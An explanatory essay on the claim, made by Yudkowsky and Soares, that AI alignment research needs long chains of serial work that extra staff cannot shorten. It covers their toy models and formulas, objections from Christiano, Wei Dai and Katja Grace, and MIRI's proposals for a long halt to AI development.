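# Serial time and the development of safe AGI

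## Serial time and where the claim comes from

Serial time is the calendar time that a piece of work needs because some of its steps cannot begin until others have finished. Several writers on AI safety hold that making advanced AI safe requires a great deal of serial time, and that neither money nor extra staff can replace it. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. Their view affects practical decisions, such as whether a safety-minded researcher should take a job that also helps to advance AI, and how far ahead of its competitors a careful project would need to be.

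An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. It includes testing how systems behave, building tools to inspect their inner workings, and developing mathematical theory about goals and decisions.

Capabilities research is work on making AI systems able to do more, whatever people use them for. It includes larger training runs and better training methods. A project can be both safety and capabilities research. For example, a technique for supervising a model on tasks too hard for its supervisors to check may also make the model more useful, and so bring AGI closer.

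### Researcher-years and calendar years

A researcher-year is the work one researcher does in a year. Ten people working for one year and one person working for ten years both supply ten researcher-years, but they may not make the same amount of progress.

A painter has a door that needs a primer, an undercoat and a top coat, and each has to dry overnight before the next goes on. The job takes three days, though the brushwork takes only an hour or two. Thirty painters could finish thirty doors in those three days, but working together on one door would not get it done any sooner than the third day.

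Painting the thirty doors is parallel work, meaning that people or machines can divide it and do the parts at the same time. The three coats on one door form a chain of dependent steps, because each coat must dry before the next. The serial depth of a body of work is the length of its longest such chain. Research has these chains too, because there are questions that nobody can pose properly until they have the answer to an earlier one.

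A simple formula puts the two together. Suppose a body of work contains W researcher-years in total, its longest chain takes D years, and N researchers share it. The time T to finish is then at least

T ≥ max(D, W/N).

Hiring raises N, which lowers W/N but doesn't change D. Once N is larger than W/D, further hiring doesn't bring the earliest possible finishing date forward. A shorter chain would lower D, and so would greater serial speed, which is how fast one researcher gets through a chain of dependent steps. In the door example, that means skipping the undercoat or buying paint that dries faster.

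### Three claims that people often run together

Discussions of serial time mix three claims, and evidence for one of them is not always evidence for the others:

- (a) alignment research contains long chains of dependent steps;
- (b) these chains are longer than the chains in capabilities research;
- (c) a project that builds an aligned AGI takes longer than a project that cuts corners.

A careful project could be slower even if alignment research contained no long chains. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) gave ordinary engineering reasons for this. A careful team writes extra code, runs extra tests and has to give up some of the fastest methods. He added that alignment could be easy in theory and still slow a project down considerably in practice. In the formula, safety adds to W, so a careful team will finish later than a less careful team of the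 same size. It can catch up by hiring if the added work can be done in parallel. If the work forms a chain, the team instead needs a lead, which is the time its competitors would need to reach its present level of technology. The post *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* puts the necessary lead at more than a year.

Alignment research could also be deeply serial without the careful project losing much time. This would happen if researchers worked through the serial steps before anyone began to build. It might also happen if capabilities researchers solved much of the problem for their own reasons, a possibility raised in one reply to the forum question *What are the relative speeds of AI capabilities and AI safety?* (2020). The question itself lists ways safety work could finish first, including "more researchers" and "less necessary insights". More researchers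 lower W/N, while fewer necessary insights lower D if the insights no longer needed would have had to come one after another.

The claim with the widest consequences is that general progress in AI harms safety even when alignment research receives its full share of the benefit. This holds only if alignment research requires long chains of sequential work and capabilities research requires shorter ones. In a made-up example, alignment needs 400 researcher-years and has 20 researchers, while AGI needs 4,000 researcher-years and has 200. If only the amount of work mattered, both would take 20 years, and doubling both staffs would cut both times to 10 years.

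| Longest chains | Alignment finished after | AGI finished after |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment 20 years, capabilities 5 years | 20 years, as before | 10 years |
| Both 5 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Both 20 years | 20 years, as before | 20 years, as before |

The doubling creates a gap only in the first case, where AGI arrives ten years before anyone knows how to align it. AGI could also arrive too early in the second case if all the new staff went into capabilities research, but hiring more alignment researchers would then close the gap, whereas no amount of hiring would close it in the first case.

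### Friendly and unfriendly AI in 2013

The argument appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, on 12 June 2013. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked whether a world whose economy grew by 1% a year would be safer than one whose economy grew by 4%.

"Friendly AI", or FAI, meant an AGI built so that its goals are good for humanity and stay that way as it becomes more capable. "Unfriendly AI", or UFAI, meant any other AGI, whether or not the machine or its makers were malicious. Yudkowsky thought the AI field was mostly working towards unfriendly AI, because a general intelligence does not acquire good goals unless somebody works out how to give it those goals. He described the future as a race between FAI and UFAI.

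Economic growth would put more money and people into both friendly and unfriendly AI. But he expected work on friendly AI to be more mathematical and to depend more on insight, whereas developers of unfriendly AI could more easily combine many separate pieces. Work on unfriendly AI would therefore benefit more from additional people, and probably also from more computing power. Slower growth would delay the arrival of unfriendly AI and leave more years for steps that had to be done in sequence. He wrote that he would rather have the default date for unfriendly AI be 2055 than 2035.

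He did not recommend trying to slow the economy. He thought the effect would be very small and many of the methods risky. He was also not certain of the premise. In the discussion below the post, he put the odds at between two and four to one that friendly AI contained insight-heavy problems that were harder to divide up than the work on unfriendly AI.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that the 2013 argument rested on a long list of separate assumptions, and gave them less than a 1% chance of all being true. Yudkowsky answered that one can make almost any event look improbable by splitting the route to it into enough conditions. Another reader questioned the comparison between the two fields. He thought progress in computer chips looked more serially limited than friendly AI, since the chip industry already had about as much money as it could use and friendly AI research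 had very little. This is a serious difficulty for the argument, because growth is harmful only if alignment depends more on serial work than AGI development does, and the post offers an impression of the two kinds of work but no measurements.

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, reached a similar conclusion under Yudkowsky's post without using chains. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and receives 10 a year, while friendly AI takes 2,000 units and receives 1 a year. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If growth raises both efforts by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Either way, friendly AI has received roughly 100 of its 2,000 units by then. Growth therefore leaves the balance of research unchanged but shortens the time in which something else might change it, such as a movement that persuades more people to work on safety. This reason for wanting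 time would hold even if alignment research could be divided perfectly among any number of people, so not every argument for delay depends on serial depth.

Yudkowsky expected an AGI that would repeatedly improve its own design, using each improved version to make further improvements. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for MIRI, Yudkowsky (2013) set out open questions about how much an AI would gain from reinvesting its intelligence in this way. A system that keeps rewriting itself may lose its original goals. He thought the most likely reason for failure was the serial depth of the research needed for a theory of stable self-improvement. The second most likely was failure to solve the "goal transfer problem" of getting the right goals into the system in the first place.

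Wei Dai would have reversed the order. Stable self-improvement seemed technical to him, and the world had plenty of technical talent to recruit later. Goal transfer seemed more philosophical, and he saw far less untapped talent for that. He also thought the stability problem might be avoidable if the first friendly AI could design a completely new successor and pass on its values. People who agreed that friendly AI was hard could therefore disagree about which chain of research was the longest and whether anyone had to complete it.

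### The later statements

Yudkowsky's page on development time, dated 22 February 2017, appeared on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. He only compares a careful project with a careless one that has the same ideas and similar computing resources, and says the careful one would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less.

The serial argument reappeared on 15 July 2022, when Soares (2022) applied it to individual researchers' choices in *A note about differential technological development*. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Some researchers had used the idea to defend work that advanced capabilities, arguing that it advanced alignment more. Soares replied that such work tends to advance the parallel part of alignment research but use up serial time, which he considered scarcer. He illustrated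 this with a numerical model in which some parts of the problem take 25 years no matter how many people work on them.

The post *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes three things that people who want slower development may want: for technologies to arrive in a different order, more gradually, or later. The researchers Soares was answering were thinking about order. He objected that the order depends on the date, because alignment can come before AGI only if AGI stays far enough away for the longest chain of serial work to finish.

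His note barely discusses serial chains in capabilities research. He assumed the comparison between safety and capabilities work that Yudkowsky had made explicitly in 2013, and his model takes the date of AGI's arrival as given. One reader asked him whether building an unaligned AGI also has a serial part. If it does, and if the capabilities work in question adds only to the parallel part, that work may not bring AGI forward by much.

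### From self-improving agents to trained models

In 2013 the expected route to AGI was a new theory of agents that improve themselves. In 2026 developers are pursuing AGI with large trained models, which are neural networks that learn their abilities from enormous amounts of data, using enormous computing power, instead of having those abilities programmed by hand. These models already do part of the research used to develop their successors.

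Some of Yudkowsky's 2013 reasoning has held up well under this change. He expected the less careful route to benefit from sheer computing power, which closely fits large-scale training. His main example of serial work fits less well, because researchers now have models to study and many people can observe a model's behaviour at once, as Soares accepted. Soares thought the serial part was finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. Evidence that a theory of stable self-improvement is unnecessary would therefore count against Yudkowsky's 2013 argument but leave much of Soares's 2022 argument intact.

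The change also affects how many sequential steps fit into a year of research. Katja Grace had raised this point in a reply to Yudkowsky, *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, which accepted his other assumptions and argued that growth should make research less parallel. If the population stays about the same while each person gets more done, one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise share, and spends longer in the field before a newcomer has to start from scratch. Growth would then resemble slowing time down. Her examples were robotic cars and better coffee lids, which free some hours in the day, but hours are only part of what a researcher needs. She acknowledged the objection that growth might speed up everything except people's ability to think and prepare, though she did not find it obviously true. An AI system that did the thinking itself, faster than a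 person, would fit more steps into a year much more directly.

Others have looked for ways to do serial work in parallel. A reader of the 2013 post suggested that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that seems naturally serial, and had helped mathematicians explore new areas quickly. Ten years later, the forum question *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* asked for ways to do the same with the deep theoretical work Soares had described, but left open whether any existed.

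Most of the disagreement about serial time is about what, if anything, can shorten the longest chain of sequential steps in alignment research. More people, better tools and faster researchers are all candidates, but on the view that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, none of them may be enough.

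## The case that key alignment work must be done in sequence

In his 2013 argument, Yudkowsky assumed that work on friendly AI is harder to divide up than work on unfriendly AI. One reason he gave, in the discussion below his post, is that an AI can keep its goals while rewriting itself only if the whole design supports them. Researchers may therefore have to work out which properties of the entire system every subsystem must respect before they can safely assign the subsystems to separate teams.

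He also considered the reply that economic growth helps safety, for example by letting people develop technology for increasing human intelligence sooner. He answered that the same progress would bring unfriendly AI closer, and that anyone can make growth look good by counting one benefit and ignoring the earlier deadline.

When Paul Christiano challenged the argument, Yudkowsky gave odds for its main steps:

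- 5:1 or 10:1 that the long-term future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI;
- between 2:1 and 4:1 that friendly AI divides less well than unfriendly AI;
- at least 10:1 that economic growth affects AI work, since a richer world would have more AI researchers.

Multiplying these as if they were independent, with exactly 10:1 for the last, gives a probability between 50% and 66%. Yudkowsky called the step about dividing the work the main weak point. He thought the opposite claim, that friendly AI work is easier to divide, was weaker still, and that this was enough to make growth look harmful on balance. This comparison gives little indication of the size of the harm, which would be small if the two kinds of work differed only slightly.

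### Soares's 1,000 researcher-years

In a model Soares proposed in 2022, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The other 100 come in four 25-year chunks. These four can be done in parallel, with one researcher on each, but adding more researchers wouldn't finish any of them sooner.

In the bound T ≥ max(W/N, D), the total work W is now 1,000 researcher-years and the serial depth D is 25 years. With N = 40 researchers, both terms equal 25 years. Four people work on the long chunks for all 25 years, while the other 36 complete five short chunks each, for a total of 180 chunks and 900 researcher-years. Everyone finishes in year 25. A forty-first researcher lowers W/N to 24.4 years, but the long chunks still take 25.

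| Researchers | W/N | Earliest finish | If AGI is 26 years away | If AGI is 24 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 years | 50 years | 24 years late | 26 years late |
| 40 | 25 years | 25 years | 1 year to spare | 1 year late |
| 41 | 24.4 years | 25 years | 1 year to spare | 1 year late |
| 400 | 2.5 years | 25 years | 1 year to spare | 1 year late |

Now suppose some research advances both alignment and capabilities. It completes all 900 researcher-years of the parallel work at once, but also brings AGI forward from 26 years away to 24. The long chunks still finish in year 25, a year too late. Soares called this "a death sentence" because he expects an AGI that nobody knows how to align to kill everyone.

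Losing two years makes the work finish too late here because the chain takes almost all the time available. If AGI were 40 years away, the same exchange would greatly help a team of 20. The team would finish in 25 years instead of 50, and AGI would still be 38 years away.

Because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, it is more useful to calculate how likely the two years are to matter. Someone who thought AGI equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now would give the long chunks a 62.5% chance of being finished first. Bringing every possible date forward by two years lowers that to 57.5%. Most research projects presumably move the date by much less than two years, and so reduce the chance by proportionally less. One reader asked Soares for an estimate of this kind, and suspected that a project's other effects, such as its influence on the attitudes of future AI developers,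 often matter more than its effect on the date.

Soares also offered a more realistic version of the parallel work, in which 1,800 people work for 10 years, but only a tenth of them do the job correctly, and only half the time. That again comes to 900 useful researcher-years, so extra people can make up for mistakes in this part of the work. He did not make the same adjustment to the long chunks, where a researcher who did the job correctly half the time would need 50 years instead of 25.

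### Why the steps might take so long

Hiring more people can speed up work that must be done in sequence if it shortens each step. But if each step has a minimum duration, hiring can't shorten the sequence below the sum of those minimums. One reader of Soares's note imagined three stages of at least five years each. Past a certain point, newcomers to a stage could only work on projects that others were already doing, so the whole sequence would take at least 15 years.

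Yudkowsky uses an example from AI to show that researchers can take a long time to adopt a simple idea. Each unit in a neural network applies a small formula, called an activation function, to its input. For decades, researchers used sigmoid functions, which squeeze the input into a narrow range. Most of them later switched to ReLU, which leaves positive inputs alone and turns negative ones into zero. Yudkowsky thinks that an equally simple solution to alignment may exist, but that AGI will arrive while researchers are still using the equivalent of sigmoids.

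Another forum user replied that such insights come partly by luck. If one takes decades on average and only a few years remain, there may still be a 10–20% chance of finding it in time. Others answered that alignment probably needs several insights. The difference is large. If each insight takes τ years on average and is equally likely to come at any moment, the chance of finding k of them in turn within t years is

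P = 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!), where x = t/τ.

If each insight takes 30 years to find on average and 5 years are left, the chance of finding one is about 15%, two about 1%, and three less than 0.1%. If ten times as many researchers would find each insight ten times as fast, the chance of finding all three rises to about 23%. Hiring can therefore speed up a series of discoveries that depend on luck, even if they have to come in order. Soares's argument needs steps that stay slow for a reason other than luck.

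Soares suggested that some ideas need one person to think about a subject for years. His examples were Einstein's theory of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, the branch of mathematics that studies shapes defined by equations. He found it hard to imagine such results without a researcher going away for several years to rebuild the relevant concepts. Ten people cannot easily reinvent a tenth of a theory each, because changing one definition changes what the others have to be.

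Whole fields may need longer still. Soares thinks a field often grows up around slightly wrong concepts, which the next generation replaces. Its students have learned enough technique to see the remaining problems and are young enough to try a different approach. He sees this pattern in mathematical analysis and quantum physics, among other fields. If alignment needed three such replacements, 25 years would allow just over eight years for each, which he thought fast. A reader with experience of new academic fields estimated that a younger generation usually takes 20 to 30 years to develop serious criticisms of the founders' ideas. At that speed, three rounds would take 60 to 90 years. Neither writer counted cases, so both figures are impressions.

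Soares also found that leading alignment researchers did not speed one another up. Yudkowsky, Christiano and John Wentworth each followed a different approach, and newcomers capable of leading research tended to start their own. Assistants and close collaborators might roughly double a leader's speed, but Soares had tried and failed to get several research leaders to work in the same direction. In his simplified illustration, every approach eventually works but takes 30 years, so the answer comes 30 years after the first person started, no matter how many others join.

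He accepted that real approaches differ in length and that adding more of them helps somewhat. If n approaches begin together and each takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, the shortest takes 20 + 20/(n + 1) years on average. That is 30 years for one approach, 24 for four and 22 for nine, but never less than 20.

Researchers may also have failed to work together because there were so few of them. Another researcher, who had worked in universities, estimated that two competent people have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing an outlook and getting on well enough to make each other more productive. At those odds, the 45 possible pairs among ten researchers would probably not include even one good match, while the 4,950 pairs among a hundred would include about 5 to 25. Hiring might therefore produce more useful partnerships than one would expect from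 the small field of 2022, although each pair would still have to work through its own steps in sequence.

### Which alignment work is serial

Soares's rule of thumb was that alignment work is easier to divide among researchers the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave, and more serial the more it needs a good theoretical framework. His clearest example of parallel work is a very large number of people studying an artificial mind. They might learn how it thinks if researchers could build comprehensible minds and good tools for looking inside them. He could imagine this study taking up most of the researcher-years spent on alignment, though he doubted that researchers would get that far.

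Much current work falls somewhere in between. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, people can divide many of the observations among themselves, but somebody first has to find a good way to interpret a given type of network. One reader pointed out that small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits learn features that people cannot interpret, while the features of larger networks trained on photographs mostly make sense. Some serial steps may therefore have to wait for more capable models, in which case capabilities research uses up serial time but also allows those steps to begin.

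Another reader objected to giving serial work priority because it may be unclear which research belongs to the longest chain until some of the parallel work is done. People who choose projects because they look serial could spend years on a chain that turns out not to matter, when experiments on existing models might have warned them.

Soares did not oppose all alignment research that might advance capabilities. He was much more favourable to agent foundations, the theoretical study of agents and optimization, because he thought its progress was more serial and its researchers were less likely to publish record-breaking AI systems. He acknowledged that unusual theoretical work is less likely to bring AGI closer but might bring it much closer if it does, whereas someone else would often have found a mainstream result a few months or years later anyway.

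This theory has the modest aim of using mathematics to clarify more abstract questions, according to a reply to a reader who had taken it to be "provable alignment" and doubted that it would get beyond toy problems. The reply added that nobody can settle by deduction whether a system is aligned. It also quoted Yudkowsky's standard, under which he would accept an AGI that carried out one crucial task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He and Soares expect even that to take long chains of sequential work.

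### The missing measurements

The 25-year figure is an assumption, and Soares gave no calculation for it. He called his model a toy and said his real view was more complicated. A reader asked whether anyone had estimated what fraction of alignment research has to be serial, but even a good estimate would not show how long the work must take. If the 100 serial researcher-years came in twenty chunks of five years, they would still be 10% of the total, but 200 researchers could finish everything in five years. The argument depends on the length of the longest chunk, and none of Soares's historical examples shows how long that would be for alignment.

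He also didn't estimate how much of capabilities research must be done in sequence. If that research had its own 26-year chain of sequential steps, adding parallel work could not move AGI from 26 years away to 24.

One reader suggested that AGI needs only larger versions of existing systems and some experiments with adjustments. If so, companies can reach it mainly by spending more, which would support the missing assumption. But this would also weaken the case against much alignment research, because, as another reader argued, work on interpretability or on better ways of instructing models would then hardly affect when AGI arrives. The sigmoid example raises a similar difficulty, because the slow discovery took place in capabilities research. Yudkowsky's view requires that developers can reach AGI without waiting for such discoveries and that alignment researchers need them.

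It is also not enough to show that alignment research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. A critic of Soares pointed out that four times as many people hardly ever finish a large task four times as fast, whether they are designing chips, writing web applications or building an unaligned AGI.

### Mathematics and engineering

Another objection was that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theoretical science, where work is unusually serial. Engineering work is much easier to divide among people, and technology often advances quickly in wartime, when governments assign many more people to it. If aligning an AGI is an engineering problem, a large enough effort might solve it quickly.

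A defender of Soares replied that Soares had chosen theoretical examples because alignment is not yet an engineering problem. Wartime engineers usually know what they are trying to build, whereas alignment researchers, on this view, don't know what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody has invented a suitable framework, many engineers could share the work of implementing it and making the many small improvements.

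This reply weakens the objection, but it also means accepting that much of alignment work may eventually be easy to divide among researchers. The disagreement is then about how long the first stage takes and whether anyone needs to complete it. Engineers have often made useful things before anyone had a full theory of them. A reader of Soares's note suggested that a practical craft of alignment might be good enough for systems up to a certain level of ability. If so, Soares's conclusion would not necessarily follow for those systems.

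A recent experiment with AI agents shows how well mathematical work can be divided once the framework exists. *FormaTheoria* (2026) is a project to translate published mathematics into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On one result about finite groups, Glauberman's Z* theorem, the agents took 51.4 hours working through the proof in sequence and 12.3 hours working on parts of it in parallel, which is 4.2 times as fast. The parallel run used 45.7% more tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write. Dividing the work increased the total amount of it, which W/N doesn't account for.

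The agents were translating mathematics that people had already worked out and published. Their result supports the claim that work is easy to divide once someone has found the right concepts, but it does not show how long it takes to find them.

### Attempts to divide theoretical work

Some people who accept the argument have looked for ways to speed up the serial work. Brendan Long, answering the forum question *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, suggested freeing researchers from everything except research. Other people could cook for them and mow their lawns, experts could answer their questions directly, and assistants could gather their reading. He also suggested connecting researchers who work on the same problems. Another contributor wondered about paying for on-call tutors in advanced mathematics.

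Most of these ideas would speed up serial work, but the same steps would still have to be done in sequence. Even so, if support doubled the speed of the people working on Soares's 25-year chunks, the chunks would take 12.5 years, and AGI in 24 years would no longer come too early. It is unclear whether such a large speedup is still possible, because Soares said that the 25 years already assumed a great rush.

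A different proposal was to set up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, and to expect perhaps 1% of them to succeed. Having many teams work in parallel improves the chance that one of them has chosen a workable approach, but it doesn't shorten the time that approach takes.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post imagined a project like the Manhattan Project, with thousands of researchers and strict rules against leaks. This secrecy could let Friendly AI researchers share more of their work without helping anyone build unfriendly AI. The commenter thought this might not remove the need for serial depth, and usually considered the project politically impossible.

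### Halting AI for decades

MIRI now argues for a worldwide halt, mainly to prevent the early development of superintelligence, AI that is much more capable than people at every mental task. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, recommends taking the time to build a deep scientific understanding of AI systems. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs and restrict research on better AI methods, potentially for decades.

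Scher and colleagues base the length of the halt on uncertainty. They think alignment is probably difficult, and that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. They would therefore prepare for a long halt that governments could later shorten. This argument does not depend on long chains of sequential work, since a problem might take decades simply because it was large. But one of their suggested conditions for ending the halt, a strong research field with a record of solving alignment problems over several years, does take serial time. Extra staff could produce more results each year, but the record would still take several years to build.

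The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, draws on the serial argument. Some people concerned about AI had wanted to advance it quickly, so that the most capable systems would always need most of the world's computing power and nobody could suddenly run thousands of them. The site's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* calls this suicidal while alignment remains so far from solved. People do not learn how to give AIs the intended goals by building more of them sooner. The page refers readers to Soares's writing on the need for serial effort.

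Time alone would not be enough, however. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that humanity could probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Without retries, it argues, even three hundred years of theory would very likely lead to a wrong answer, and a superintelligence built on that answer might leave nobody to correct the mistake. It compares this to astronomy, where scholars agreed that the Sun went round the Earth until Galileo used a telescope to see moons going round Jupiter. If alignment theory needs new evidence in the same way, a long halt would help most if researchers could use it to find safe ways of testing their ideas.

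Calls for a long delay also come from outside MIRI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, and that the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. He thinks such a slowdown likely requires an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, and he names the MIRI draft as one possible model. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States could pause alone for only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

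One critic of the MIRI draft agreed that the world might need to halt for decades, but did not agree that it definitely does. He objected that a ban on AI research would also slow alignment research, and wanted the draft to compare extra years without capable models with extra years in which researchers could experiment on them. In another discussion, a supporter of a long pause gave about a 60% chance that alignment requires difficult philosophical work that needs significant serial time and that AI can only partly help with. He thought that even a 15% chance would justify an indefinite pause. Someone replied that, at 15%, an additional researcher might do more good by working on the other 85% of cases. Both can be right, because a government may reasonably halt a technology over a 15% chance of disaster, while a researcher who cannot bring about a halt has to choose the work most likely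 to help.

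## The case that alignment research gains from people, money and models

Delaying AGI helps only if the longest chain of alignment work would otherwise finish too late. Suppose this chain would take D years at today's pace and AGI is G years away. Economic growth, extra funding or better tools might make work on the chain a times as fast and work on AGI b times as fast. The chain then takes D/a years and AGI arrives after G/b years, so alignment comes first if

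a/b > D/G.

If a and b are equal, the order stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a to be smaller than b. Some of their critics think a can be as large as b. Others think D is much shorter than 25 years, or that most of the useful work cannot begin until AI systems are more capable.

### Growth as slower time

On 24 June 2013, Katja Grace replied to Yudkowsky's post, arguing that growth lets each person get further in a working life. In the formula, growth raises *a*.

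If a robotic car frees an hour of driving for a researcher who works eight hours a day, and the ninth hour of thinking is as good as the others, a is 9/8. A 25-year chain then takes 22.2 years. With AGI 26 years away, growth could make AGI research up to 17% faster and the chain would still finish in time, compared with 4% if the researcher gained no time. But even someone who thought for 16 hours a day would only raise a to 2, while a richer world could multiply the number of AGI researchers and computers many times over.

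Growth could also reduce the number of handovers between researchers. Suppose a line of research needs 60 years of work, and each researcher starts when the previous one retires, has a 30-year career, and spends the first five years of it learning the subject. Three people in turn would finish in 75 years. If growth doubled the speed at which they learned and thought, two people would finish in 35. The work would be done 2.14 times as fast, so it would gain slightly on AGI research that had only doubled in speed.

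If people go on thinking and learning at the same pace, the research still takes 75 years. Grace's argument therefore works only if growth speeds up thinking, or at least frees a lot of time for it.

Grace counts it as a loss when a researcher retires and a beginner takes over, but in Soares's account of how fields develop, this is often how a field gets rid of bad concepts. Economic growth does not make generations pass faster, so if alignment needs three generations of researchers, it will take as long in a rich world as in a poor one.

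Yudkowsky made a related point to Paul Christiano in the discussion of his post. He asked whether friendly AI research would be in a better or worse position if the world had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003. He thought this was a subtler question than whether a poorer world would be wiser, but he suspected that faster growth mostly means people face the same decisions after less time to develop deep theories.

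He was more confident about computer hardware. He thought humanity would have a much better chance of survival if computing power had grown by only 4% or 5% a year. Developers would need better algorithms to make up for weaker machines, and people might find ways to increase human intelligence before anyone built an AGI. Cheaper computing raises b directly, but in 2013 it did little to raise a.

### Speeding up everything

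Christiano considered it neutral for everything to speed up by the same factor (a = b), since the same things would happen in the same order, only sooner. The value of faster growth therefore depends on what doesn't speed up as much. Ageing and natural disasters keep their own pace, and he expected wars and accidents to speed up less than the things people are trying to do. As long as most people are trying to do good things, faster growth should be good overall.

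Suppose the risk of a major war is 0.5% a year and AGI is 40 years away. The chance of such a war before AGI is about 18%. If everything except war goes 25% faster, AGI arrives in 32 years and the chance falls to about 15%. Christiano thought this benefit alone was several orders of magnitude larger than any harm from making AI research more parallel.

Applied to AI, the same reasoning implies that speeding up all AI progress, including alignment research, is roughly neutral. Soares objects that some steps in alignment research do not speed up. Both arguments depend on what doesn't speed up with everything else, which is mainly war, accidents and ageing for Christiano, and the slow thinking that alignment requires for Soares.

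Christiano's list of the assumptions behind the 2013 argument had five items:

- whether AI is friendly matters more to the future than anything else;
- the outcome will come fairly soon, and relevant AI work has already begun;
- it depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable;
- the main obstacle to this theory, compared with work on unfriendly AI, is its serial depth;
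- a 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how parallel AI work is.

He wouldn't give any of these claims more than a 50% chance. Five independent claims at 50% each have about a 3% chance of all being true, and he put the actual chance below 1%. He guessed that even if all five were true, one year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only 0.002% worse. Multiplying this by a 1% chance gives an expected loss of 0.00002%, or one part in five million.

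Yudkowsky replied that any event looks improbable once a critic splits it into enough conditions, which he called an "unpacking fallacy". He aimed this mainly at the third and fourth items, which he said were really one claim, that friendly AI contains problems of insight that are hard to divide up. He did not see why it mattered whether AGI came soon. He also argued that if AI decides the future, growth matters mainly through its effect on AI, so the last claim was not independent of the first.

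Christiano replied that events that happened were often unlikely beforehand, like any winning lottery number. He also denied that the opposite view could be broken down in the same way, because Yudkowsky's story needs several things to be true together and could be false in many ways.

Yudkowsky was right that some of the five claims overlap, so multiplying them as if they were independent makes the product too low. But merging them doesn't make the effect larger. He answered that he was asking only whether growth helps or harms, not by how much. That answer works if growth has no other important effects on the far future, which Christiano disputed. Yudkowsky later wrote that the debate had made him question his conclusion, though not yet reject it.

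This reflected a disagreement about how AGI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself very quickly and then determine everything that followed. Christiano gave this a fairly small probability. Even if it happened, he expected better education and public debate to help, for instance by making someone more likely to delay running a dangerous system.

Christiano also objected to the idea that more researchers could make AI less safe. He compared AI to a dam whose safety depends on engineers understanding it before they build it. It would be strange to say that hiring more engineers makes them less likely to understand the dam just because one of them might stumble on an improvised design. But the comparison is imperfect, because a badly understood dam tends not to work, which gives its builders a reason to wait, while a badly understood AGI might work very well and still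 have the wrong goals.

### How much one more person adds

Christiano was working on alignment at the AI company OpenAI when AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, interviewed him in August 2019. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failing to align AI would make the future about 10% worse on average, and that a thousand people working full time for 20 years might halve that loss. One extra person might then contribute a thousandth of that five-point improvement, or one part in 20,000 of the value of the future, though he warned that he had made these numbers up.

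The estimate assumes that the thousandth person is about as useful as the first, whereas in Soares's model, adding people beyond the fortieth does not bring the finishing date forward.

Christiano's optimism came partly from computer science. Many problems about algorithms turn out to be impossible. Of the rest, he said, researchers can solve many in about a year and many others in 10 or 100 years. A clearly stated problem rarely remains hard after ten years of serious work. One exception is factoring large numbers, where researchers have found a long series of slightly better methods rather than one breakthrough. He thought messier problems were less likely to be impossible and more likely to simply need a lot of work.

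Christiano's examples from algorithm research suggest that alignment will probably require either a fairly short chain of successive steps or many small improvements that many people can divide among themselves. But those examples begin with a precisely stated problem. If alignment researchers still lack the right concepts for stating their problem, as Soares thinks, we can learn little from the examples about how long finding those concepts will take.

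Christiano's own history gives some support to both sides. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said his picture of alignment had changed greatly over the previous six years, mostly because he had reasoned badly at the start. He used to think an AI had to understand exactly what people want over the very long term. He now thought it might be enough for an AI to respect people's short-term wishes, keep them informed and let them correct its course. A leading researcher thus needed several years to revise a basic concept, as Soares would expect, but the revision made the problem smaller and may have removed some steps from the chain.

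### Institutions and money

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post, owencb, thought that extra work on friendly AI would be only slightly less effective than it first appeared, because institutions such as peer review already divide serial work.

Peer review and good textbooks can save time when one researcher builds on another's result. Suppose a chain of research has five steps. Each step takes two years, and the next researcher then spends a year checking and understanding the result, so the chain takes 15 years. If reviewers and textbooks cut that extra year to a month, the chain still takes 10 years and 5 months, because they don't shorten the research itself.

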